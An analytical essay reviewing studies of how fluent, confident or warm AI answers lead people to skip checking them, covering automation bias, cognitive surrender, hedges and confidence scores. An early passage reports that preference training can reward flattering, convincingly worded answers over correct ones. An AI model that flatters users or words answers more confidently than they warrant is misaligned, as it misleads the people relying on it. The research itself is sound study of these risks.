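Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark (2024) on two models from the LLaMA family. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. So a model can contain information about truth that affects what it writes, which is hard to reconcile with Magnus's claim that it has no notion of truth. But the researchers supplied the statements, so the result doesn't show that a model has similar information about its own answer on an obscure bridge, or that the answer would convey this information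 to the user with a word like "probably".

Training can strengthen or weaken the link between fluency and accuracy. Developers can train a model to give correct and well-supported answers, as Butlin and Viebahn note, but they also train models on people's preferences. Maynard cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that human raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that flattered their views to a correct one. The automated scoring systems used in training sometimes scored such answers higher too. Where that happens, training rewards confident wording whether or not the answer warrants it.

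*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, argues from experience that the connection between fluency and knowledge is weak. People asked about seventeenth-century Spain or crop rotation will generally say they don't know, unless they want to impress. Its author found language models much less willing to say so, and says they routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries of reproductive biology. This is one person's impression of 2025 models on a few subjects.

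None of this measures how well current assistants' hedges match their errors. Maynard cites no such measurement, and Magnus asserts, but does not test, that chatbots' expressions of confidence are independent of their claims. A test would group many of an assistant's answers by how confidently they are worded and compare the groups' error rates. It would have to include questions people ask in passing, because an assistant that hedges sensibly about medicine may still state every local date without hedging. Until such tests are done, the third step of the argument is plausible for an assistant's prose but unproven for its hedges.

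### The developer's reputation

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* treats reputation as central to assertion, because people keep track of who is right about what. They may trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography, and they judge a remark less harshly if the speaker called it a guess. Someone who publishes a model's text as their own makes this record unreliable, since readers can no longer tell whose judgment they are assessing. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, similarly warns that generated text can erode accountability and obscure who meant what.

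Like a neighbour, an AI developer has a reputation, but it has more to lose. Outsiders can put thousands of questions to an assistant and publish the results, which nobody does to a neighbour. The developer can then retrain the model. The assistant would resemble a thermometer with a button for complaints about wrong readings. A walker who checks the thermometer doesn't mind whether it makes assertions, as long as the complaints make it more accurate.

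But an error harms a developer's reputation only if somebody notices it. The walker never learns that the bridge opened in 1934, so the developer loses nothing. Low-stakes errors are especially likely to go unnoticed because few people look for them. Magnus adds that when the public ridicules a particular answer, the developer may correct that answer without fixing the general weakness. A developer's reputation also covers every subject. It can support a belief that the assistant is usually right, but the walker can't learn from it whether the assistant tends to go wrong on this subject.

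### Right on average

Suppose an assistant gets 95 per cent of its answers right, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. As with the assistant that was right 80 per cent of the time, fluency does not change the odds that an answer is right, so a user who knows the record can reasonably be 95 per cent confident in a fluent answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones from the prose.

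Even the 95 per cent may not apply to the walker's question. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions are about well-known subjects, and the assistant gets 891 of these right, or 99 per cent. The other 100 are about obscure subjects, and it gets 59 right, which brings the total to 950. The opening date of a small town's bridge probably belongs with the obscure questions, where about two answers in five are wrong, so the walker who relies on the overall record is far too confident. If the obscure answers read as smoothly as the others, the walker cannot tell from the text that they are less reliable.

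Hedges could help a great deal even if overall accuracy stayed the same. Say the assistant expresses doubt about 100 of its 1,000 answers, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. Hedged answers are then right 70 per cent of the time, and the others about 98 per cent. A user who reliably checks the 100 hedged answers will find 30 errors, whereas one who picks answers at random would have to check about 600 to find as many. If the assistant hedged at random, the 100 hedged answers would include only about five errors, and the hedges would be no more useful than the prose for finding them.

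Such information can also come from sources other than the assistant's own wording. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes testing how a model behaves around a particular recommendation, and treats the result as distinct from the model's confidence. The tests sort recommendations into four groups: those without support in the situation the user described, those supported only once the user fills in certain details, those supported throughout that situation, and those still supported beyond it. This method suits advice better than dates, since the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on the user's circumstances. A model could also give the same wrong year however the question was asked, so stable behaviour can't replace checking the archive.

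## Experiments that raise the stakes of relying on AI advice

A user who stood to lose money over the bridge's date would have more reason to visit the archive. Researchers tested similar ideas in flight simulators long before chatbots existed. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

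The aid gave no alert for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. They needed only a glance at a gauge to check the aid, although they also had to keep a symbol on a moving target.

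In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer such errors when researchers held them accountable for accuracy. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that assigning accountability to pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

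### Film questions with wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) raised the stakes of relying on a language model's advice. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

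Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as suspending judgment, but a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36 per cent of questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the model.

The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used stored answers. Anyone who asked about the uniform, which is white and red, saw one of three wrong replies: blue, yellow with black trim, or white with dark blue trim. With this change, suspension was 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it.

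Participants otherwise lost nothing by being wrong, so in Studies 2 to 4 half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In Study 2, participants were told this rule once and rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 repeated the rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing. Study 4 was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

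In the table, wrong answers are those left after subtracting suspended and correct ones, and the percentages are rounded.

| Study | AI advice | Money at stake | Suspended | Correct | Wrong | Advice requests, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | 17% | 28% | 55% | – |
| 2 | No | Yes | 21% | 33% | 46% | – |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1% | 10% | 89% | 5.44 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2% | 17% | 81% | 4.93 |
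| 3 | No | No | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| 3 | No | Yes | 41% | 27% | 32% | – |
| 3 | Yes | No | 2% | 11% | 88% | 5.27 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 8% | 16% | 76% | 4.53 |
| 4 | No | No | 35% | 27% | 38% | – |
| 4 | No | Yes | 39% | 27% | 34% | – |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1% | 7% | 92% | Automatic |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 7% | 14% | 79% | Automatic |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

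Financial incentives led people to ask for advice less often, and in all three studies they increased correct answers among people with AI. Among people without AI, they did so only in Study 2. The bonuses used by Enke and colleagues and by Speckmann and Unkelbach had the same limit, since motivation doesn't give people facts they don't know. People with AI, however, could improve just by ignoring the advice and using whatever they remembered of the film.

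Few people seem to have done this when nothing was at stake. The scoring rules accepted "green" for a turtle that one stored answer described as green, and "white" for the uniform, so someone who copied every stored answer could average as many as 2 in 18 right, or 11 per cent. People who had AI and no money at stake got between 7 and 11 per cent right, which they could have done by copying alone.

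### Whether low stakes "erode" vigilance

Study 3 gives modest support to the idea that people start with some caution and lose it when little depends on being right. Among people without AI, suspension was 41 per cent with money at stake and 32 per cent without. Among people with AI, it was 8 per cent with money at stake and 2 per cent without. But access to AI lowered suspension by 30 points or more whether or not money was at stake. If low stakes were the main reason people accepted the AI's answers, paying them to be right should have removed much of that effect.

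Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would increase suspension, but by less when people could get an answer from the AI. None of the three studies found a significant interaction between money and AI availability. In Study 3, money raised suspension by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Roughly pooling the three studies gives a difference of 2 points in the predicted direction, with a margin of error from 6 points in that direction to 2 in the other. A large interaction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

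The result also depends on whether one measures the change proportionally or in percentage points. In Study 3, money more than quadrupled suspension among people with AI and raised it by just over a quarter among people without it. Proportionally, stakes therefore mattered more when AI was available, the opposite of the prediction. Percentage points seem better because they measure how many more questions people left unanswered.

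Suspension also differs from vigilance, because a participant could examine the AI's answer carefully, find nothing wrong and accept it. The number of requests for advice may be a better measure of vigilance toward the source, and people did ask less often when they could lose money.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspension can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was so unreliable, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Many had probably used assistants that were right more often than not, and several leading models answered most of these six questions correctly when the researchers tried them in July 2026. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would suspend judgment as rarely if the advice were usually right. If the advice were usually right, answering instead of suspending judgment would often be a good decision.

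The experiments support the claim that low stakes make people slightly less willing to say they don't know, and that having an answer in front of them makes them much less willing. This is a weaker claim than "low stakes erode vigilance".

### Why larger sums might not help

The most anyone could win or lose in these experiments was 60 cents. This is a small sum, but the basic payment for taking part was only 30 pence. Based on the averages in Study 3, a person with AI and money at stake would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, close to the basic payment. A person without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

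Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger stakes would restore more suspension. Their payment rule gives a reason to doubt it. Let $q$ be a person's own estimate of the chance that their answer is right, $G$ the gain from a right answer, and $B$ the loss from a wrong one. Answering is better than declining when

$$qG > (1-q)B, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{B}{G+B}.$$

If a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong answer loses 10 cents, people should answer whenever they are more than 50 per cent sure, and the same would be true with 10 dollars. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, so a typical participant would expect to gain by answering however large the sums were. Larger sums could still help by making people think harder or look for other evidence, and so become less sure of a wrong answer.

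A harsher penalty would work more directly. If a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 90, people should answer only when they are more than 90 per cent sure. Many serious decisions are similarly lopsided. A parent who guesses a drug dose saves a phone call to the pharmacist if the guess is right, but could harm the child if it is wrong.

The researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up. In Studies 3 and 4, people without AI got about 27 per cent right with or without money at stake, which suggests that few searched for the answers even when doing so could earn them money. But the sums were hardly worth the time a search would take, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would verify an answer that mattered to them.

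### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides a person's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they might with a calculator.

Their three main experiments used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

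In the first experiment (359 participants), people without AI solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71 per cent when its answer was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Although about half of the AI's answers were wrong, access to AI raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender' to describe what happens*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles on which they used the chat. They used it on 53 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed bad advice on about 42 per cent of those puzzles. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, because the AI gave the wrong answer that people find most tempting. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent correct is therefore a better measure of the harm.

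Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong answers if they had more reason to be careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without AI.

| Result | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
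|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved puzzles when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved puzzles when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Frequent users, when the AI was right | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Frequent users, when the AI was wrong | 26.8% | 40.6% |

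People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people without them, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all advice. But frequent users, who consulted the AI on at least two puzzles, still did about 44 points better when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with a gap of about 50 points without the bonus and feedback.

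The bonus and feedback also raised people's accuracy on the puzzle they faced without AI, by 22 points, compared with 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Seeing a wrong AI answer, rather than having no AI, lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the bonus and feedback and about 19 points with them. The comparison is rough because each person faced only one puzzle without AI, but it suggests that bad advice hurt motivated people more, since they could have solved more of the puzzles themselves.

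Shaw and Nave's results can't show how much of the change came from higher stakes, because everyone who received the bonus also received feedback. The bonus raised what participants could lose, and the feedback could make them think the AI was more likely to be wrong. Someone who learns that two copied answers were both wrong has good reason to doubt the next one, even with no money at stake. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

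When Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, correct answers rose by only 5 to 7 points among people with AI. That may mean feedback caused much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks were also very different. A little arithmetic can often check the answer to a puzzle, such as the prices of the bat and the ball, but not the colour of a football uniform. The walker has neither arithmetic nor feedback to show that the bridge's date is wrong.

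The word "surrender" also implies more than the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave used people's final answers to classify the cases in which they consulted the AI and it was wrong. Across the experiments, people followed the wrong answer in 73 per cent of these cases, which counted as surrender. In another 20 per cent, they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. But the final answers don't show how much people scrutinised the AI's explanation before following it.

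Other researchers have started using the term, including in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which keeps the distinction from offloading. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published critique or direct replication. The film experiments provide some independent support, because a different team using different questions also found that bad advice made people less accurate and more confident.

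### When higher stakes don't improve judgment

In one small experiment, higher stakes seem to have made people rely more on bad advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They worked first alone, then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. One group learned that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other learned that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but needed higher accuracy to keep the full amount.

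The high-stakes group spent longer on its diagnoses with the AI but was no more accurate. It also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have deferred to the AI because they found it hard to check their own judgment. The persuasion research also found that a credible source could influence even careful readers when the arguments were ambiguous.

This is weak evidence that higher stakes generally backfire. The sample was small, and the two groups differed in the money, the disease and the accuracy target. Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the instructions may not have changed how much people felt was at stake.

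Theory gives a reason to expect higher stakes to reduce some kinds of deference. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one. The person does better by accepting the AI's answer when

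$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

Suppose a person values the effort of working out their own answer at 2 cents, and a right answer earns 10 cents while a wrong one loses 10 cents. They should accept the AI's answer unless their own is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. If the reward and penalty are a dollar each, the margin shrinks to 1 point. Low stakes can therefore make it reasonable for people to accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

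The model assumes that people know how likely the AI is to be right, but the participants in the film experiments did not. Higher stakes directly reduce deference only when people defer to save effort. If someone thinks an AI is 80 per cent accurate when it is 10 per cent accurate, higher stakes won't correct the mistake unless they lead the person to investigate.

Holstein and colleagues also tested whether paying people to work independently would help. They asked 180 people to identify distorted images, with AI advice and a five-minute limit. A comparison group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The comparison group simply accepted the AI's answer on 51 per cent of images, and the bonus group on 13 per cent. But the bonus group was slightly less accurate, at 63.2 per cent compared with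 64.3.

Some participants got around the rule by choosing to solve an image themselves, then entering the answer the AI had already given them. One explained that they would do this to get the bonus even if the AI was right. A third group could earn a bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This group was slightly more accurate than the comparison group, at 65.3 per cent, and the gain came from encouraging people to question the advice that was most likely to be wrong.

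### Varying stakes and fluency together

None of these experiments varied how fluent the advice was. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. But their participants saw only well-written answers, and a one-word answer such as "blue" might have had the same effect. People may also have trusted the AI for other reasons, or felt safer giving an answer that wasn't their own.

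Researchers have studied wording and incentives separately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which people relied less on bad advice when checking it was more worthwhile, and other work in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual people answered hard geography questions using AI answers that expressed different degrees of confidence. But confidence isn't the same as fluency, since "It is definitely Bolivia" is no easier to read than "It is possibly Bolivia".

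No published experiment seems to have varied both the user's stakes and the fluency of an AI's answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach came closest by varying payment and repetition, but their statements didn't come from an AI and participants couldn't look anything up. The comparison of well-written and clumsy paragraphs proposed earlier would fill this gap if participants had different amounts at stake.

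Suppose fluent wording raises acceptance of false claims from 60 to 70 per cent when stakes are low, and from 40 to 45 per cent when they are high. Fluency would then matter more at low stakes, as the seven-step argument predicts, but the interaction would be 5 percentage points, which is hard to detect. Study 3 of the film experiments, which had 843 participants, would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of about 12 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction as reliably would take about 4,700 people, if their answers varied as much as they did in that study.

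The choice of stakes also matters. In the earlier example, where a search took a dollar's worth of time, fluent wording changed the decision to search only for people with between $25 and $125 at stake. An experiment that compared $5 with $500 would miss this effect, so researchers would need at least one level between $25 and $125. They could keep the sums affordable by making the search quicker. If it took ten cents' worth of a participant's time, the range would fall to between $2.50 and $12.50.

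The researchers would also have to record whether people searched. Most of the AI's answers would have to be true, because otherwise participants could do well by rejecting everything, and the researchers would learn little about how people treat an assistant that is usually right.

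## How often people check AI answers, and what changes it

Biswas and Lin studied how people respond to chatbot answers outside experiments, when nobody is paying them to judge the answers well. They used a language model to classify what users typed directly after each answer in two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 per cent of these, the user asked for support (for example, "What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

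The 28.7 per cent figure probably overstates how often users check what assistants tell them. The walker's question about the bridge wouldn't count towards it. Biswas and Lin's classifier set aside about 121,000 replies that had nothing to do with the answer, such as a question about the weather, and a user who reads an answer and closes the app leaves no reply to classify. Both omissions raise the percentage by leaving out people who probably accepted what they read. Many of the replies set aside must have followed answers with nothing to check, but if all of them counted as acceptance, the share would fall to 21.6 per cent. Including the people who left without replying would probably lower it further.

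The records also leave out checks that users make elsewhere, unless a user finds a mistake and tells the assistant, which counts as disputing the answer. Users can also dispute an answer without checking it, because they already know the right answer or believe they do. After accepting one answer, users disputed the next one 10.1 per cent of the time and asked for support 8.2 per cent of the time, so a good part of the 28.7 per cent may come from people who already had another answer in mind.

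Users questioned or disputed 30.3 per cent of answers in a collection of conversations they chose to share publicly, and 25.2 per cent in a collection of conversations they agreed to have recorded. The rate may be higher in the shared conversations because people enjoy sharing a chatbot's mistakes, but the collections also differ in the chatbots they cover.

Conversations vary widely around the average. Biswas and Lin looked separately at those with at least five relevant replies. In the tenth where users were most sceptical, they questioned or disputed at least 70 per cent of the answers.

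The AI company Anthropic (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, all from one week in January 2026 and all with several exchanges. Its AI Fluency Index, in which "fluency" means skill at working with AI, not ease of reading, records which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Users kept refining earlier answers in 85.7 per cent of conversations and told Claude how to interact with them in 30 per cent.

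In 12.3 per cent of conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or something similar. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. But they were 14.7 points more likely to explain their goal and 9.7 points more likely to keep refining the result, so they weren't putting in less work overall. The drop in questioning is more surprising because, across the whole sample, users who refined answers were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

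Anthropic suggests that users may not see a need to question something that looks finished, which would fit the argument about fluency. It also offers two explanations that don't involve carelessness. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout. Users may also test the product elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Running a program is often a better test than asking Claude whether it works, so these users might have verified more even though less of their checking was visible.

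### Who opens another page

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded the outside checks that conversation logs miss. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered correctly and could look for the answer anywhere. Each question came with a web-search button, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants opened.

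Most participants looked up either every question or none. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people opened outside pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. When Yazan and colleagues later asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, most described a more selective approach.

| | Every question | Some questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an outside page that wasn't an AI tool | 82 | 54 | 63 |
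| How participants described their checking | 33 | 115 | 51 |

The 51 people at the bottom right didn't mention checking. Only 54 people had a mixed record, so at least 61 of the 115 who described selective checking had treated every question alike. Some may have consulted other AI tools selectively, and others may have found all six questions equally doubtful. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about what people say in surveys about their checking.

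Participants were also no more likely to open an outside page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who opened more pages didn't get more answers right, probably because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites disagree. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became better known and many websites credit the elephants. The chance that a check catches an error, $d$ in the inequality $p \times d \times L > c$, is low for such questions even when someone makes the effort.

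Participants who consulted other AI tools got more answers right. But they did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so their higher scores may reflect differences between participants rather than help from the tools.

Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. People with more trust were much less likely to open an outside page, whereas the chatbot's tone and the correctness of its answer made no clear difference. Yazan and colleagues call this trust "prior", but they measured it after the six questions. By then, participants who had looked things up might have found several mistakes and trusted the chatbot less. We can't tell from the data whether trust reduced checking, checking reduced trust, or both.

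Some people check answers even though they trust the source. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) quotes a user who usually trusts a chatbot that has all the necessary data, but will "always check the response". This fits Sperber and colleagues' view that vigilance is compatible with trust. Users in the same study most often said they checked because of mathematical errors and invented references. Such errors are fairly easy to notice, because the sum doesn't add up or the book doesn't exist. People who have never noticed errors in answers on a topic don't have the same reason to make a habit of checking them.

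Yazan and colleagues probably recorded more checking than occurs in everyday use. Most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew that researchers were recording the pages they visited, and they had a search button in front of them.

### Length and tone

An AI answer can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were mostly too hard for participants to answer themselves, and the models got 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when given the models' default explanations.

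In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Long explanations take more work to read than short ones, so this isn't an effect of fluency as defined here. Readers may take length as a sign of knowledge or effort, which would fit Maynard's theory about signals that a language model can produce with almost no effort.

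Overconfidence of this kind could make worthwhile checks seem pointless, but Steyvers and colleagues measured only people's confidence, so their results can't show whether people would have searched less.

A conversational style can have a similar effect on belief. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news story). Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

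Liao and Sundar think many people start out prejudiced against machines, expecting them to lack human intuition, and that a conversational style weakens this prejudice. If so, the style makes people somewhat less cautious. More caution would have helped them in this experiment, but it could also lead people to reject good advice.

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth by giving half their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to talk further. It gave the same answers as the neutral chatbot, rewritten in a friendlier style. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people opened other pages. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

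Yazan and colleagues emphasise this effect on wrong answers because it was statistically significant and the effect on right answers was not. But the two estimates were almost the same size, and the one for right answers only just missed significance. Warmth may make people agree with the chatbot somewhat more whether or not it is right. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together.

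### Hedges and confidence scores

If smooth, confident prose makes people believe too much, hedges might correct that. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence, and participants' own confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, a measure based on the probability it gave to its answer, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

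This shows what hedges could do if they carried good information, but not whether assistants' hedges do so now. In ordinary conversations, hedges seem to make little difference to what users type next. Biswas and Lin found that after an answer that expressed uncertainty, users were about 10 per cent more likely to ask for support and 4 per cent more likely to dispute the answer, compared with accepting it. Even these small differences may not be due to the hedges, because assistants probably hedge more on difficult questions, where users might have queried the answer anyway.

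A hedge can do harm if it gives no information about whether the answer is right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation. The question was about house plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. In the wrong physics answer, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, giving an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

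Participants who saw such a sign gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 on a five-point scale and wrong answers 3.62. The averages for answers marked as confident and unconfident were also 3.77 and 3.62. The signs therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and there was no evidence that their effect differed between right and wrong answers. When participants later learned whether the chatbot had been right, they lost more trust in it after a confident mistake than after a hesitant one. That loss of trust can't protect users who, like the walker, never find out whether the answer was right.

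People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took "85 per cent" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right. One thought a confident chatbot must already have verified the answer and that there was no need to check it again. A high score would lead this user to skip checking, even if the developer meant it only as a rough guide to when checking was needed.

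More detailed uncertainty scores can also discourage people from looking elsewhere. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that got about half of them wrong. Each answer had links and a search box beside it. Some participants saw no information about the AI's confidence. The rest saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a separate score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the AI was least certain about.

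People who saw a score for each step clicked on fewer links and made fewer searches than people who saw no scores. One explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. The scores came in a diagram of points for and against the answer, so the diagram, rather than the scores, may have made further checking seem unnecessary. Shading individual words didn't clearly reduce checking, but people who saw the shading agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people who saw no shading or scores.

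The simplest display, a single score, looks the most promising. People who saw it reported searching the internet for just over half of the AI's wrong answers and about 40 per cent of its right ones. Without any score, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the score helped people decide when to search, but neither it nor any other display made their final answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the AI was often too confident in its wrong answers, and that the questions were hard even for people who searched. One participant reported carefully checking answers online and still got half of them wrong.

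### Sources and verification buttons

An answer is easier to check if it comes with a source. In Biswas and Lin's records, 31.9 per cent of answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that about a third of the supposed mentions weren't real. The second understates what users saw, because the saved conversations often leave out links that appeared on screen. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that assistants often appeal to authorities without making them easy to check. For example, "According to local records, the bridge opened in 1931" sounds better supported than the date alone, but doesn't tell the user which records to look up.

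A source can reassure people who never open it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much. One user Warren and colleagues interviewed liked having links but would probably not follow them when in a hurry. Another took a link as a sign that the chatbot had done some research, but a link is a reason to trust the chatbot only if the linked page supports the answer.

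The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave working links with its answers, but these made up only about 1 per cent of the outside pages participants opened, excluding AI tools. Counting only clicks on those links would therefore have missed nearly all the checking. The search button was an easy alternative, and searching may have been the better choice, since a chatbot that has misunderstood a question is likely to link to pages that fit its mistake.

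Liao and Sundar tried making it easier to check an assistant's answers. In their health experiment, one group had an optional button that showed whether evidence supported the assistant's claim, and a second group had to click it. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth had no help. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone did not lower it. According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option.

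People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking changes minds. The experiment also couldn't show whether the buttons made people more discerning or just more distrustful of every answer, because everything the assistant told them was false.

The buttons made checking easy because one click gave a clear verdict in a few seconds, so $c$ was very low and $d$ was high in the inequality. Under those conditions, nearly half of users might check even a claim that hardly matters to them. A developer can't easily offer the walker such a button, because one that reliably gave the right date for an obscure bridge would need a source that the assistant could have used to answer correctly in the first place.

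### Whether people check more when mistakes matter

None of the conversation records measures what users stood to lose, and the topic of a conversation is a poor substitute. Biswas and Lin found that among longer conversations, 14.0 per cent of those about technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 12.4 per cent of those seeking information and 5.2 per cent of those about writing. Technical mistakes may harm users more, but they are also easier to notice, for example when a program doesn't run. A request to improve the wording of an email may produce no factual claims worth questioning.

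In Anthropic's study, users questioned Claude less when it produced something like a program or a report for work, even though these probably matter more to them than a passing question does. This finding is compatible with a strong effect of stakes if users tested the products outside the conversation, but counts against one if they didn't.

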